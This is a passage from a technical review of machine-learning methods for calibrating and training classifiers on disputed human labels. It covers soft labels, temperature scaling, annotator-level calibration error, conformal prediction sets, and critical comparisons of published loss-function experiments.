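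Drawing 20 of each item's 100 votes and using their shares as a prediction gives an estimate of how small the errors could realistically be. On an item with a 62/25/13 split, such a sample differs from the full set of votes by an average total variation of about 0.10. Two such samples had almost the same distribution of errors across items, with a KL divergence of 0.004 between the two distributions. The divergence between RoBERTa's error distribution and the first sample's was 0.69 before scaling and 0.61 after it.

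Baan and colleagues also call total variation a proper scoring rule. They overlook its bias when each item has few votes, though that bias is small with 100 votes per item.

A model may also be more uncertain on the items where annotators disagree more, yet still be too confident on all of them. For yes-or-no labels, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore reports both the distance between the human and model distributions and the correlation between their variances. The variance of an item with a "yes" share of p is p(1 − p). If a model's variance were a third of the annotators' on every item, the correlation would be perfect even though the model understated every disagreement.

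### Calibration over groups of items

Matching every item's votes is a much stricter requirement than calibration in the usual sense, which requires only that predictions be right on average over items that receive the same prediction. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes three versions of calibration in the usual sense, and each can be applied to disputed items by treating a random annotator's vote as the "correct" label.

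- Top-label calibration requires that, among items whose top label gets 70%, that label receives 70% of the votes on average.
- Per-class calibration requires the same for every label separately, including labels to which the model gives a low probability.
- Joint calibration requires that, among items with the same full prediction, the average vote shares equal that prediction. Few datasets have enough items to test this.

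Tao and colleagues measure the first version by drawing one vote per item, computing ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and averaging the result over 100 draws. This annotator ECE has a floor above zero, because even a perfect model's accuracy on sampled votes differs from its confidence by chance. With 100 items in a bin at 60% confidence, the average gap is about 4 percentage points. Repeating the draw does not help, since ECE takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging. Comparing confidence with the average vote share in each bin avoids most of the problem:

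annotator ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |average confidence in bin b − average vote share of the top label in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of items in the bin and N the total.

Per-class distributional ECE repeats this for every label. For label k, it bins all items by the probability the model gave k and compares the average probability in each bin with the average vote share for k. It then averages the errors over labels. This catches mistakes that the top-label version misses. If annotators split 0.6/0.4/0 and the model predicts 0.6/0/0.4, the top-label error is zero and the per-class error is 0.27. With many labels, the average can hide a large error on one of them, because most labels have a probability near zero on most items. A developer who cares about one rare label should look at its error separately.

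### What bins hide

Suppose 90% of annotators would object to each comment in one half of a dataset, and 30% would object to each comment in the other half. A model that predicts a 60% objection rate for every comment has an annotator ECE of zero, although each prediction is off by 30 percentage points.

The Brier score exposes this. Let p be the true share of objectors for a comment, q the predicted share, and c the average of p over all comments that receive the same prediction. If y is 1 when a random annotator objects and 0 otherwise, the average squared error for this label is

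E(q − y)² = E(q − c)² + [Var(p) − Var(c)] + E[p(1 − p)].

The first term is reliability, the squared version of calibration error. Var(c) is resolution, which measures how far the predictions separate comments with different shares of objectors. The bracket is the variation in those shares that the predictions miss, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the grouping loss. The last term is the variance of a single vote, which would remain even if the model predicted every p exactly.

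| Predictions for the two kinds of comment | Annotator ECE | Reliability | Grouping loss | Irreducible variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The model that predicts 1.0 and 0.4 has the worst calibration error of the three but is far more useful than the one that always predicts 0.6.

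The constant prediction also has higher entropy (0.67 nats) than the votes do on average (0.47). A calibrated model that cannot tell items apart has to be more uncertain than the annotators, because its probabilities reflect uncertainty about the item as well as annotator disagreement. This may be why the temperature-scaled RoBERTa's entropy was too high.

The grouping loss is hard to measure with one label per item. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide items with similar confidence into regions of the input space and check whether outcomes differ between regions, which gives only a lower bound on the loss. Measuring it is easier with repeated votes. If m ≥ 2 annotators voted on an item and a share p̂ objected, p̂(1 − p̂) × m/(m − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the item's irreducible variance. For a three-to-two split, the estimate is 0.30. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the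 single-vote Brier score leaves the part that a better model could remove.

### Why majority labels give too low a temperature

Developers usually choose the temperature T by minimising cross-entropy against majority labels on a held-out calibration set. Tao and colleagues prove that this gives a lower temperature, and so more confident predictions, than minimising cross-entropy against the votes. Their proof assumes a group of disputed items on which the model's top label is the majority label and already has more probability than its share of the votes.

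The result holds more widely than that. Write β for 1/T, zᵢ for the logits, tᵢ for the target shares and qᵢ for the scaled predictions. The cross-entropy for one item is −β Σ tᵢzᵢ + ln Σ exp(βzᵢ), and its slope in β is

Σ qᵢzᵢ − Σ tᵢzᵢ.

Fitting therefore finds the β at which, over the whole calibration set, the average logit under the predictions equals the average logit under the targets. Switching from soft labels to majority labels changes only the average under the targets, which becomes the average logit of the majority label. For any reasonably accurate model, this is higher than the vote-weighted average it replaces, so the slope of the loss at the soft-label solution becomes negative. Because the loss is convex in β, its minimum moves to a higher β, which is a lower temperature, even if the model is not overconfident.

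For a single item with a 60/40 annotator split and logits of 2 and 0, fitting the temperature T to the soft label gives 4.9, at which the model predicts 60/40. Fitting it to the majority label gives no best temperature, because the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. The same is true of any calibration set on which the model always picks the majority label. Only items where the model and the majority differ keep the fitted temperature above zero, so it depends on how often the model misses the majority, not on how much annotators disagree.

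A second proposition states that the error on an item, meaning the gap between the top label's confidence and its vote share, does not shrink as the votes become more evenly split. It assumes that confidence is unrelated to the entropy of the votes, that the majority share falls as entropy rises, and that confidence is at least as high as the vote share. Without the last assumption, the error can shrink, as when a model with a constant confidence of 80% is off by 20 points on a unanimous item and by nothing on an 80/20 item. The error still rose steadily with entropy in the three combinations of dataset and model that Tao and colleagues plotted. Both propositions concern individual items and do not imply that ECE over a whole dataset must rise.

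Fitting a temperature to majority labels can improve calibration against the majority while worsening it against annotators. This happened in an experiment on a small artificial dataset with three clusters of points, two with unanimous labels and a middle one with labels split 70/30. A small network was trained on majority labels, and a temperature was then fitted to majority labels as well. The fitted temperature was 0.62, so scaling made the network more confident. Majority ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while annotator ECE rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard calibration methods gave almost the same annotator ECE (9.70% and 9.65%).

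### Results on four datasets

Tao and colleagues then tested two models on each of four datasets. CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI have real votes. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain photographs of skin lesions, and for these they simulated the annotators, nine per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. The table shows annotator ECE in percent, without scaling and with temperatures fitted to four targets.

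| Dataset and model | No scaling | Majority labels | Soft labels | One vote per item | Smoothed majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.37 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 | 4.16 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 2.65 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 | 9.34 |
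| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 21.28 | 17.04 | 7.10 | 7.47 | 15.49 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 | 5.05 |
| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 37.55 | 24.65 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 7.36 |

Unlike in the artificial example, fitting the temperature to majority labels improved annotator ECE in all eight cases, because the models were already very overconfident. Fitting it to soft labels helped much more. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with soft labels.

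Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts each logit using all the others, is more flexible than temperature scaling, but this did not make up for fitting it to majority labels instead of annotators' votes. It had a higher annotator ECE than plain temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases when fitted to majority labels. When it was fitted to the votes, its annotator ECE was lower than that of soft-label temperature scaling in all eight.

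The results on skin lesions are weaker evidence than those on real votes because the simulated annotators' errors depend only on the consensus diagnosis. A textbook melanoma and a borderline one therefore get the same expected disagreement. Results on these two datasets show that the methods can recover a known pattern of confusion, but not that they would match how dermatologists disagree about particular images.

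The ChaosNLI scores near 3% also cannot distinguish the better methods from one another. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 2.7% from chance variation in the sampled votes if the roughly 1,560 test items were spread evenly over the ten bins that the top label's confidence can fall into when there are three labels.

The gains look smaller by Brier score, which fell only from 0.537 to 0.520 for RoBERTa-Large when soft labels replaced majority labels. Isotonic regression, fitted to how often annotators chose the top label, had an annotator ECE of 2.65% on the same data, but its Brier score of 0.549 was worse than that of the temperature fitted to majority labels. It corrected the average confidence in each group but did not bring the full predictions closer to the annotators' votes.

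These Brier scores are too high to be distances from the vote shares, which is what the paper's formula implies they are. Under that formula, predicting one third for every label would score at most 0.34, given the reported agreement of about 67% on ChaosNLI. The published figures probably include the irreducible variance, which does not affect the differences between methods.

The method in the last column of the table needs only the majority labels. It uses label smoothing, which mixes each majority label with the same amount of uniform probability. The amount is one minus the model's average probability for the majority label. This worked well when the model's uncertainty happened to resemble the annotators' disagreement. For the ViT on ISIC 2019 the two differed, and the temperature came out at 3.98 instead of 2.68. In a separate comparison, a fixed 10% of smoothing raised annotator ECE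 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H to 7.44%, from 3.90% without smoothing.

Tao and colleagues suggest that developers who also need a low majority ECE calibrate to the votes first and then apply ordinary temperature scaling. If the first step is also temperature scaling, the second undoes it, because the two temperatures multiply and the majority labels determine their product.

### Why one vote per item is enough

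The slope derived above depends on the votes only through the average of Σ tᵢzᵢ over the calibration set. The expected logit of a random vote equals the vote-weighted average for its item, so replacing every soft label with one random vote leaves the expected slope unchanged. The noise in each vote largely cancels over thousands of items. With one vote for each of 5,000 CIFAR-10H images, the fitted temperature averaged 3.17 over five runs (standard deviation 0.04), compared with 3.18 for the full soft labels. In the table, the two targets never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points.

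With a fixed number of votes, collecting one vote on each of many items gives a more precise estimate of calibration against annotators than collecting many votes on a few items, because new items also average out the differences between items. Each vote has to come from a randomly chosen annotator, because a majority label or a supervisor's final decision would bring the bias back. One vote per item is not enough to estimate the irreducible variance or to find which items the model gets wrong.

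### A larger gap in a less controlled comparison

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared the two kinds of temperature for three ResNets on CIFAR-10H and three BERT-type models on each half of ChaosNLI. In all nine cases, the temperature fitted to soft labels was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high as the other and gave a lower Brier score against the votes, by 0.002 to 0.003 on images and 0.045 to 0.134 on language.

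The direction of the gap agrees with the theory, but majority labels are probably not its only cause. Dogah fitted the majority temperature on a separate validation set using cross-entropy, but fitted the soft-label temperature on half of the test items using Brier score, which was also used to evaluate both. ChaosNLI consists of items chosen for disagreement, so a temperature fitted on other data could be too low for it regardless of which labels were used. For the SNLI part, BERT-large's majority-fitted temperature was 0.98, so the model needed almost no correction on the validation set, yet its majority ECE on ChaosNLI was 0.155.

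The soft-label temperature improved majority ECE in five of the six language cases, for example from 0.241 to 0.041 for DistilBERT on the MNLI half. It would be expected to worsen majority ECE if the type of label were the whole explanation. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same items with the same loss and found Brier differences of only 0.017 and 0.020 on ChaosNLI, although with different models.

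Dogah also reports that the gap grows with model size on images and on the SNLI half. The evidence for this is thin. The image gaps differ by only about 0.001. On the SNLI half, the largest model was 53% accurate and the smallest 75%, so size is confounded with how well each model had learned the task. On the MNLI half, the order reversed.

### Prediction sets

Some systems output a set of plausible labels instead of probabilities. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A common version takes the probability the model gave to the correct label of each calibration item and sets a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. The set for a new item contains every label whose probability reaches the threshold. The guarantee holds for any model if the calibration and new items are exchangeable, meaning that their order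 carries no information.

When prediction sets are calibrated on majority labels, the coverage guarantee applies only to majority labels. If annotators split 60/40 on an item, a set containing only the majority label counts as correct but includes only 60% of their votes.

In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) found this problem in a dermatology dataset with 1,949 test cases and 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered plausible, and the researchers turned the rankings into shares, with a second choice counting half as much as a first. Prediction sets calibrated to include the top condition in 73% of cases contained only 62% of the dermatologists' total share.

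Monte Carlo conformal prediction addresses this by drawing several labels per calibration case from the experts' shares and using all of them to set the threshold. With ten draws per case, coverage of the experts' shares reached 73% on average. The prediction sets grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57, which burdens a doctor who has to consider each one.

Drawing one label per case preserves the usual coverage guarantee of 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate, but the result varies with the draw. Drawing several labels per case makes the result more stable, but copies of the same case are not exchangeable with a new one, and the proven guarantee drops to 1 − 2α. For a target of 73%, that guarantees only 46%, although actual coverage stayed close to the target. The guarantee is weaker because the method averages p-values, and an average of valid p-values is only certain to be valid after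 doubling. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) restores the 1 − α guarantee by using e-values, which are non-negative random quantities with an expected value of at most one. An average of e-values is still an e-value, so it does not need to be corrected in this way.

Coverage is an average over cases, so it can hide errors much as bins do. A method could reach 73% coverage by including all of the experts' shares on half of the cases and only 46% on the other half.

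Calibrating to votes also fails when the votes do not reflect the annotators' doubts. In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026), annotators systematically gave faint or noisy sources the same label, often unanimously, even though they were unsure. The votes therefore had low entropy on the most ambiguous images, which may be why the prediction sets had too little coverage despite the Monte Carlo method. The paper recommends collecting more annotations per image. That would help if the agreement were due to chance, but annotators who follow the same convention for faint sources would continue to agree. Asking annotators how confident they are would address the problem more directly.

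## Training experiments on unordered labels

In theory, forward KL recovers how annotators' labels are distributed even from a few votes per item, while Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation pull predictions towards the majority label. Testing this requires changing only the loss while keeping the data and the model the same. Most published experiments instead train with cross-entropy throughout and compare majority labels with soft labels as targets.

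### The first comparisons, 2019 to 2021

Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on human votes using only one loss, cross-entropy, and one dataset, CIFAR-10H. They found that models trained on the votes generalised better to new images than models trained on other soft targets, such as another network's output probabilities.

*A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison on two more datasets, one of tweets labelled for part of speech and one of outdoor photographs (LabelMe). It also used only cross-entropy, but with four kinds of target. The table shows how often each model's top label matched a reference label, which usually came from experts.

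| Dataset | Votes per item | Trained on reference labels | Majority labels | Dawid-Skene labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 5 | 89.2% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| LabelMe | 2.5 | 97.2% | 80.4% | 83.4% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10H | 51 | 65.2% | 65.7% | 65.7% | 66.6% |

Soft labels beat both ways of reducing the votes to one label on all three datasets. They beat the reference labels only on CIFAR-10H, where the annotators were 95% accurate. On the other two datasets, the reference label received no votes on 11% of items, so no method that relies on votes could learn it from those items. Accuracy on CIFAR-10H is low because the networks were trained on only 7,000 images.

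Uma and colleagues computed the soft labels in the first two rows by passing the vote counts through a softmax, so they differ from vote shares. If four of five annotators choose one of the 12 parts of speech and the fifth chooses another, the target becomes 81% for the first, 4% for the second (down from a vote share of 20%) and 1.5% for each of the other ten. With 50 votes, a 30/20 split gives the second label only 0.005%, although its vote share is 40%. This distortion probably explains why the softmax version did no better than majority labels on CIFAR-10H (65.5%), where plain vote shares worked best.

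### Cross-entropy, KL and squared error on six datasets

The 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues covers 17 training methods and six datasets. Three of the methods train on soft labels, with cross-entropy, forward KL and squared error (the Brier score) as the losses. The researchers trained each model 10 or 30 times and averaged the results.

Cross-entropy and forward KL have the same gradient, so comparing them shows how much results vary for reasons unrelated to the loss. Their accuracies never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points, and their soft-label cross-entropies never by more than 0.08. The accuracy of squared error was within 0.8 points of theirs on five datasets, but about 3 points lower on CIFAR-10H. Squared error has a small gradient when a model is confidently wrong, which may have slowed training on CIFAR-10H.

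The CIFAR-10H results show how much the comparison between methods depends on the metric. The crowd layer in the table below is an extra layer that learns each annotator's habits during training and is removed afterwards. Lower values are better in the two middle columns.

| Training on CIFAR-10H | Accuracy | Soft-label cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 65.3% | 2.63 | 0.399 | 0.118 |
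| Soft labels, cross-entropy | 66.5% | 1.11 | 0.427 | 0.215 |
| Soft labels, forward KL | 66.6% | 1.11 | 0.428 | 0.217 |
| Soft labels, squared error | 63.5% | 1.49 | 0.431 | 0.190 |
| Repeated labelling | 68.5% | 1.06 | 0.415 | 0.217 |
| Crowd layer | 68.3% | 3.51 | 0.368 | 0.119 |

Soft labels do far better than majority labels on cross-entropy but worse on Jensen-Shannon divergence. The crowd layer has the worst cross-entropy of any method in the table and the best Jensen-Shannon divergence.

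The likely reason is that the published scores appear to be Jensen-Shannon distances, which are the square roots of the divergences. In the survey's worked example, people split 0.8/0.2, a model predicts 0.6/0.2/0.2, and the reported Jensen-Shannon score is 0.33. The base-2 divergence is 0.11, whose square root is 0.33. Taking the square root can change which model scores better. Suppose annotators agree on every photograph, but a model can only narrow the label down to "cat" with probability two thirds or "dog" with probability one third. If it predicts those probabilities, its average divergence is 0.28, better than the 0.33 for always predicting "cat" with certainty. But its average distance is 0.52, much worse than the 0.33 for certainty. The distance therefore favours overconfident models on a dataset like CIFAR-10H, where people mostly agree and the networks were wrong a third of the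 time.

Repeated labelling had the highest accuracy. To save time, Uma and colleagues showed the network each distinct label once and multiplied its loss by the number of votes for that label. Over a full pass through the data, each item's losses add up to its soft-label cross-entropy times its total number of votes, so the target is the same as in soft-label training. The gain of about two points must have another cause, such as larger updates or the way the labels fell into batches.

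On the part-of-speech and LabelMe data, the evaluation favours soft-label training. The researchers chose whichever way of making soft labels gave the best accuracy, then used the same labels to score every method. On LabelMe these were softmaxed vote counts. If a photograph has two votes for one category and one for another, its target is 46% for the first, 17% for the second and 6% for each of the remaining six, and even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 1.69. Average cross-entropy on the dataset was 1.64 for soft-label training, 2.57 for repeated labelling and 3.07 for majority labels. Much of this gap reflects which models were trained on the flattened targets, and little of it comes from better predictions of how people disagree.

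The cause of the disagreement also mattered. One large dataset records whether a phrase refers to something already mentioned, and an analysis of sample documents traced most of its disagreements to problems with the annotation interface. On this dataset, models trained on soft labels reached 92.9% accuracy, the same as models trained on single labels from MACE, which gives less weight to unreliable annotators.

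### Soft labels as a second task

*Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues, 2021) is unusual in testing reverse KL. Its networks had two outputs, one trained on a single label with ordinary cross-entropy and the other trained to predict the soft label. The paper compares three losses for the second output on part-of-speech tagging and stemming (deciding whether a given stem belongs to a word). The soft labels were also passed through a softmax, which keeps reverse KL finite. The table shows the accuracy of the first output.

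| Task and single label used in training | No second output | Forward KL | Cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, reference | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| Parts of speech, majority | 75.2% | 75.8% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Parts of speech (separate test set), reference | 85.8% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Parts of speech (separate test set), majority | 77.8% | 78.6% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
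| Stemming, reference | 73.6% | 75.6% | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| Stemming, majority | 71.3% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 77.5% |

The second output raised accuracy in every row. Reverse KL was best or nearly best throughout, but Fornaciari and colleagues found no significant difference between the losses. The losses in the two middle columns again have the same gradient, yet their results differ by up to 1.2 points, so only the stemming results may reflect a real advantage for reverse KL. Even in stemming, F1 with majority labels fell from 58.9 without the second output to 57.9 with reverse KL, although accuracy rose by six points.

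They did not measure how close the second output came to the soft labels, because they considered such distances hard to interpret. The study therefore shows that predicting votes can help a model find the single correct label, but not which loss predicts the votes best.

### Fourteen methods compared

Kurniawan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 14 training methods on six datasets. Three come from the 2023 competition: the Brexit tweets (six votes each), the English offensiveness tweets (five) and the Arabic tweets (three). The others are ChaosNLI (100 votes each), 18,000 texts labelled for moral sentiment (3.4 votes on average) and the legal problems labelled by lawyers (5.5). The last two allow several labels per text.

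The researchers trained a small language model with about 100 million parameters on every dataset, either RoBERTa or a similar model made for tweets. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 on the English datasets. They ran each combination three times and scored it by accuracy, macro F1, the soft versions of both, one minus Jensen-Shannon divergence, and entropy correlation. For texts with several labels, they used micro F1 instead of accuracy.

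The table lists the methods by average rank across datasets, models and metrics. Majority voting, the baseline for the others, is fourteenth. The loss is cross-entropy unless the table shows a different one.

| Rank | Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeated labelling | each vote as a separate example |
| 2 | Soft labels | the vote shares |
| 3 | Jensen-Shannon | the vote shares, with Jensen-Shannon divergence as the loss |
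| 4 | Annotator ensemble, hard | each annotator's votes separately; their predicted votes are then counted |
| 5 | Annotator ensemble | the same, but averaging the predicted probabilities |
| 6 | Soft macro F1 | the vote shares, with one minus soft macro F1 as the loss |
| 7 | Soft and majority labels | both, with a separate output for each |
| 8 | Soft micro F1 | the vote shares, with one minus soft accuracy (or soft micro F1) as the loss |
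| 9 | Annotator ranking, hard | majority labels, weighted by how often the item's annotators side with the majority |
| 10 | Annotator ranking | the same, weighted by the size of the majorities they join |
| 11 | Largest loss | only the vote that the model finds least likely |
| 12 | Ambiguous labelling | every label that received a vote, once each |
| 13 | Smallest loss | only the vote that the model finds most likely |

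The two simplest methods, repeated labelling and soft labels, came first. There are 78 settings, one for each of six metrics on each of 13 combinations of dataset and model, counting the two halves of ChaosNLI separately. Each method beat majority voting in 68 settings, and both beat it in 65.

Every failure was either with LLaMA or on the Arabic tweets, which have the fewest votes and are, along with the Brexit tweets, the smallest dataset. The small models never failed on English text. Of the 20 failures, 15 were on accuracy or F1 against a single label, which is what majority voting trains models to predict. The LLaMA failures may partly reflect tuning. Kurniawan and colleagues searched for good learning rates and batch sizes for the small models but used default settings for LLaMA, which may not suit all 14 methods equally well.

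A count of 68 out of 78 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the 78 results come from 13 comparisons, each scored with six metrics. The six metrics are computed on the same predictions, and some of them are highly correlated.

Repeated labelling and soft labels performed about equally well on most datasets. Repeated labelling did better with LLaMA on ChaosNLI and the Brexit tweets, and soft labels did better on the Arabic tweets. Repeated labelling makes the ChaosNLI training set 100 times larger, but training longer on soft labels did not close the gap. The researchers suggest that single votes leave a large model more freedom in how it distributes probability. But the same prediction minimizes the loss under both methods, so noise in the gradients from single votes is a more likely cause.

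### Training on the evaluation metric

In 26 settings, Kurniawan and colleagues could test whether a model trained on a metric scores best on it. The metric was Jensen-Shannon in 13 settings and soft accuracy or soft micro F1 in the other 13. In 23 of the 26, repeated labelling and soft-label cross-entropy matched or beat the model trained on the metric.

This is stronger evidence for cross-entropy than a low KL score would be, because the choice of metrics did not favor it. None of the six metrics is strictly proper, and the researchers did not use cross-entropy or KL as metrics. Three of the metrics were also training losses for competing methods.

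The comparison is also close to a three-way test of KL, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein, because one method minimises total variation, which is Wasserstein-1 with all labels equally far apart. On the datasets with one label per text, KL (as soft-label cross-entropy) came second, Jensen-Shannon third and total variation eighth. None of the other experiments described here trained with Jensen-Shannon.

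Training with soft micro F1 sometimes collapsed. On the Brexit tweets, the small model gave one label a probability of zero for every test tweet. Kurniawan and colleagues blame the imbalance between the labels. Suppose annotators unanimously call 10 of 100 tweets hateful and the other 90 harmless, and the model cannot yet tell them apart. Giving every tweet a 10% probability of being hateful yields a soft accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while giving every tweet 0% yields 0.90. The loss therefore pushes the model to 0%, where there is almost no gradient to help it recover.

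Soft macro F1 avoids this because it scores each label separately and then averages the scores. A model that never predicts "hateful" scores zero on that label and averages 0.47. A model that gives "hateful" a 10% probability for every tweet scores 0.10 on "hateful" and 0.90 on "harmless", for an average of 0.50, the highest of any constant prediction. In the experiments, soft macro F1 eliminated the collapse and had a better average rank than soft micro F1, though it still trailed cross-entropy.

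### Does Jensen-Shannon lag most where votes are few?

In theory, training with Jensen-Shannon divergence makes a model underestimate minority labels most when each item has few votes. The results of Kurniawan and colleagues are a weak test of this prediction because the datasets with few votes for training also have few votes for testing, so the evaluation has the same bias as the training. With five votes per test item, for example, a model that has learned to predict 5.7% objections gets a better average Jensen-Shannon score than one that predicts the true rate of 10%.

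Jensen-Shannon training should therefore look best when there are few votes per item and the test also uses Jensen-Shannon. The results offer weak support for this. Training on the test metric did best in only three settings, all on the moral sentiment texts, which have 3.4 votes each, and two of those settings involved Jensen-Shannon. The Arabic tweets have even fewer votes and show no such exception, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the dataset is small and its results varied a lot between runs.

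ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, so sampling bias is negligible. Jensen-Shannon training still did not outperform both simple methods there, even when scored by its own metric. A shortage of votes cannot explain why it lagged or tied, but two other weaknesses could. Its gradients are weak when a model is confidently wrong, and it favours the majority label when a model cannot distinguish between items on which people divide differently. The second problem is probably common on ChaosNLI, since models trained on its majority labels had a soft accuracy of only about 0.67.

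A direct test would train each loss on, say, five votes per ChaosNLI item and score the models against the remaining 95.

### Frozen embeddings and separate tuning

Singh and colleagues compared soft and majority labels more narrowly but tuned both carefully. They trained only a small two-layer network on fixed representations of each text or image from a large pretrained model, so any difference in results comes from how that network learned to use the same features. For each kind of label, they tried 108 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and retrained the network ten times with the best one.

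| Dataset | Items | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Forward KL, majority labels | Forward KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | 1,103 | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI | 3,113 | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 3,700 | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

CIFAR-10H-Hard is a selection from CIFAR-10H that over-represents disputed images. The politeness labels have a natural order, which the experiment ignored.

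Soft labels significantly lowered forward KL on all three datasets but significantly raised accuracy only on ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues state that KL fell by 32% on average, but in their results it fell by 32% on CIFAR-10H-Hard, 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on POPQUORN, an average of about 20%.

The evaluation favours soft labels in two ways. It scores both models by the soft-label model's training objective, and the researchers chose each model's settings by its own validation loss, so they tuned only the soft-label model for the measure used in the final test. A majority-label model with temperature scaling would be a fairer comparison, since fitting one number can remove much of the overconfidence that KL penalises, but the experiment does not include one.

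This objection applies less to entropy correlation because neither model trained on it. The correlation rose from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI and from 0.353 to 0.493 on CIFAR-10H-Hard. The reported average gain of 61% makes the improvement seem larger than it is because the starting values were low. At a correlation of 0.284, the model's entropy accounts for about 8% of the variation in human entropy. The KL of 0.319 is also far above the value of about 0.04 between two panels of 100 people.

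### Are soft labels mainly a regulariser?

Fornaciari and colleagues conjectured that predicting soft labels acts as a regulariser, meaning that it keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. If that is the only reason soft labels help, label smoothing might work as well, and it needs no extra votes. Singh and colleagues attribute the benefits to training on the correct target rather than to regularisation.

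Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, suggest that a soft-label model may do better simply because collecting new votes corrected some items' majority labels. Earlier comparisons, including the one by Peterson and colleagues, did not separate this effect from the effect of the soft labels themselves.

To do so, they recruited 480 people to relabel handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and blurrier digits from Ambiguous-MNIST, which a neural network had generated by blending two digits. For each image, about six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained each of three small networks separately on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. Comparing the first two sets of labels shows the effect of relabelling, and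 comparing the last two shows the effect of softness. The table gives results for LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, measured against the new labels. In the table's soft labels, an "unsure" counts half as much as a "yes".

| Test images | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: new majority | Accuracy: soft | KL: original | KL: new majority | KL: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.181 |
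| MNIST, disputed | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% | 2.214 | 1.661 | 0.669 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, unanimous | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% | 0.529 | 0.266 | 0.262 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, disputed | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% | 1.612 | 0.905 | 0.479 |

Relabelling changed the majority label on about 3% of MNIST images and 33% of Ambiguous-MNIST images. It accounts for most of the accuracy gain on unanimous Ambiguous-MNIST images, 14.8 of 18.8 points. Soft labels added the other 4 points, and 4.4 points on the disputed images.

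The effect on KL is larger and, for LeNet, limited to disputed images. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that human soft labels are mainly useful as a regulariser, which improves calibration on difficult images and makes repeated training runs more alike. The model becomes less sure only where people disagree, which could reflect something more specific than regularisation, but a generic remedy for overconfidence could produce much the same pattern. Most of an overconfident model's KL comes from images where it is wrong or where people voted for several digits, so making it less confident on every image would also help mainly on those.

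The variation in the networks' confidence across images is better evidence of item-specific learning. On MNIST, the correlation between LeNet's confidence in an image and the share of annotators who were ever unsure about it was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels. However, this type of analysis normally uses the training images, and if it did so here, the soft-label network had already seen how people divided on each one. The rise in entropy correlation that Singh and colleagues found is more convincing because it concerns new items, although softening every prediction would also change that correlation somewhat.

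The original labels of Ambiguous-MNIST partly test whether any soft target is good enough. They are soft because they are distributions produced by a network, yet models trained on them had the highest KL from the human votes. Soft labels are evidently not enough when they put probability on the wrong digits. The test is only partial because the labels' most likely digit also differs from people's on a third of the images, which would hurt any model trained on them.

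The main results include no comparison with label smoothing or temperature scaling, so they don't show how much of the gain a simpler method would achieve. An informative control would shuffle the soft labels among images with the same majority label. This would keep the overall amount of softness but remove the information about which images people find hard. Any advantage of the real soft labels over the shuffled ones would then come from the votes on each image.

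## Training experiments on ordered rating scales

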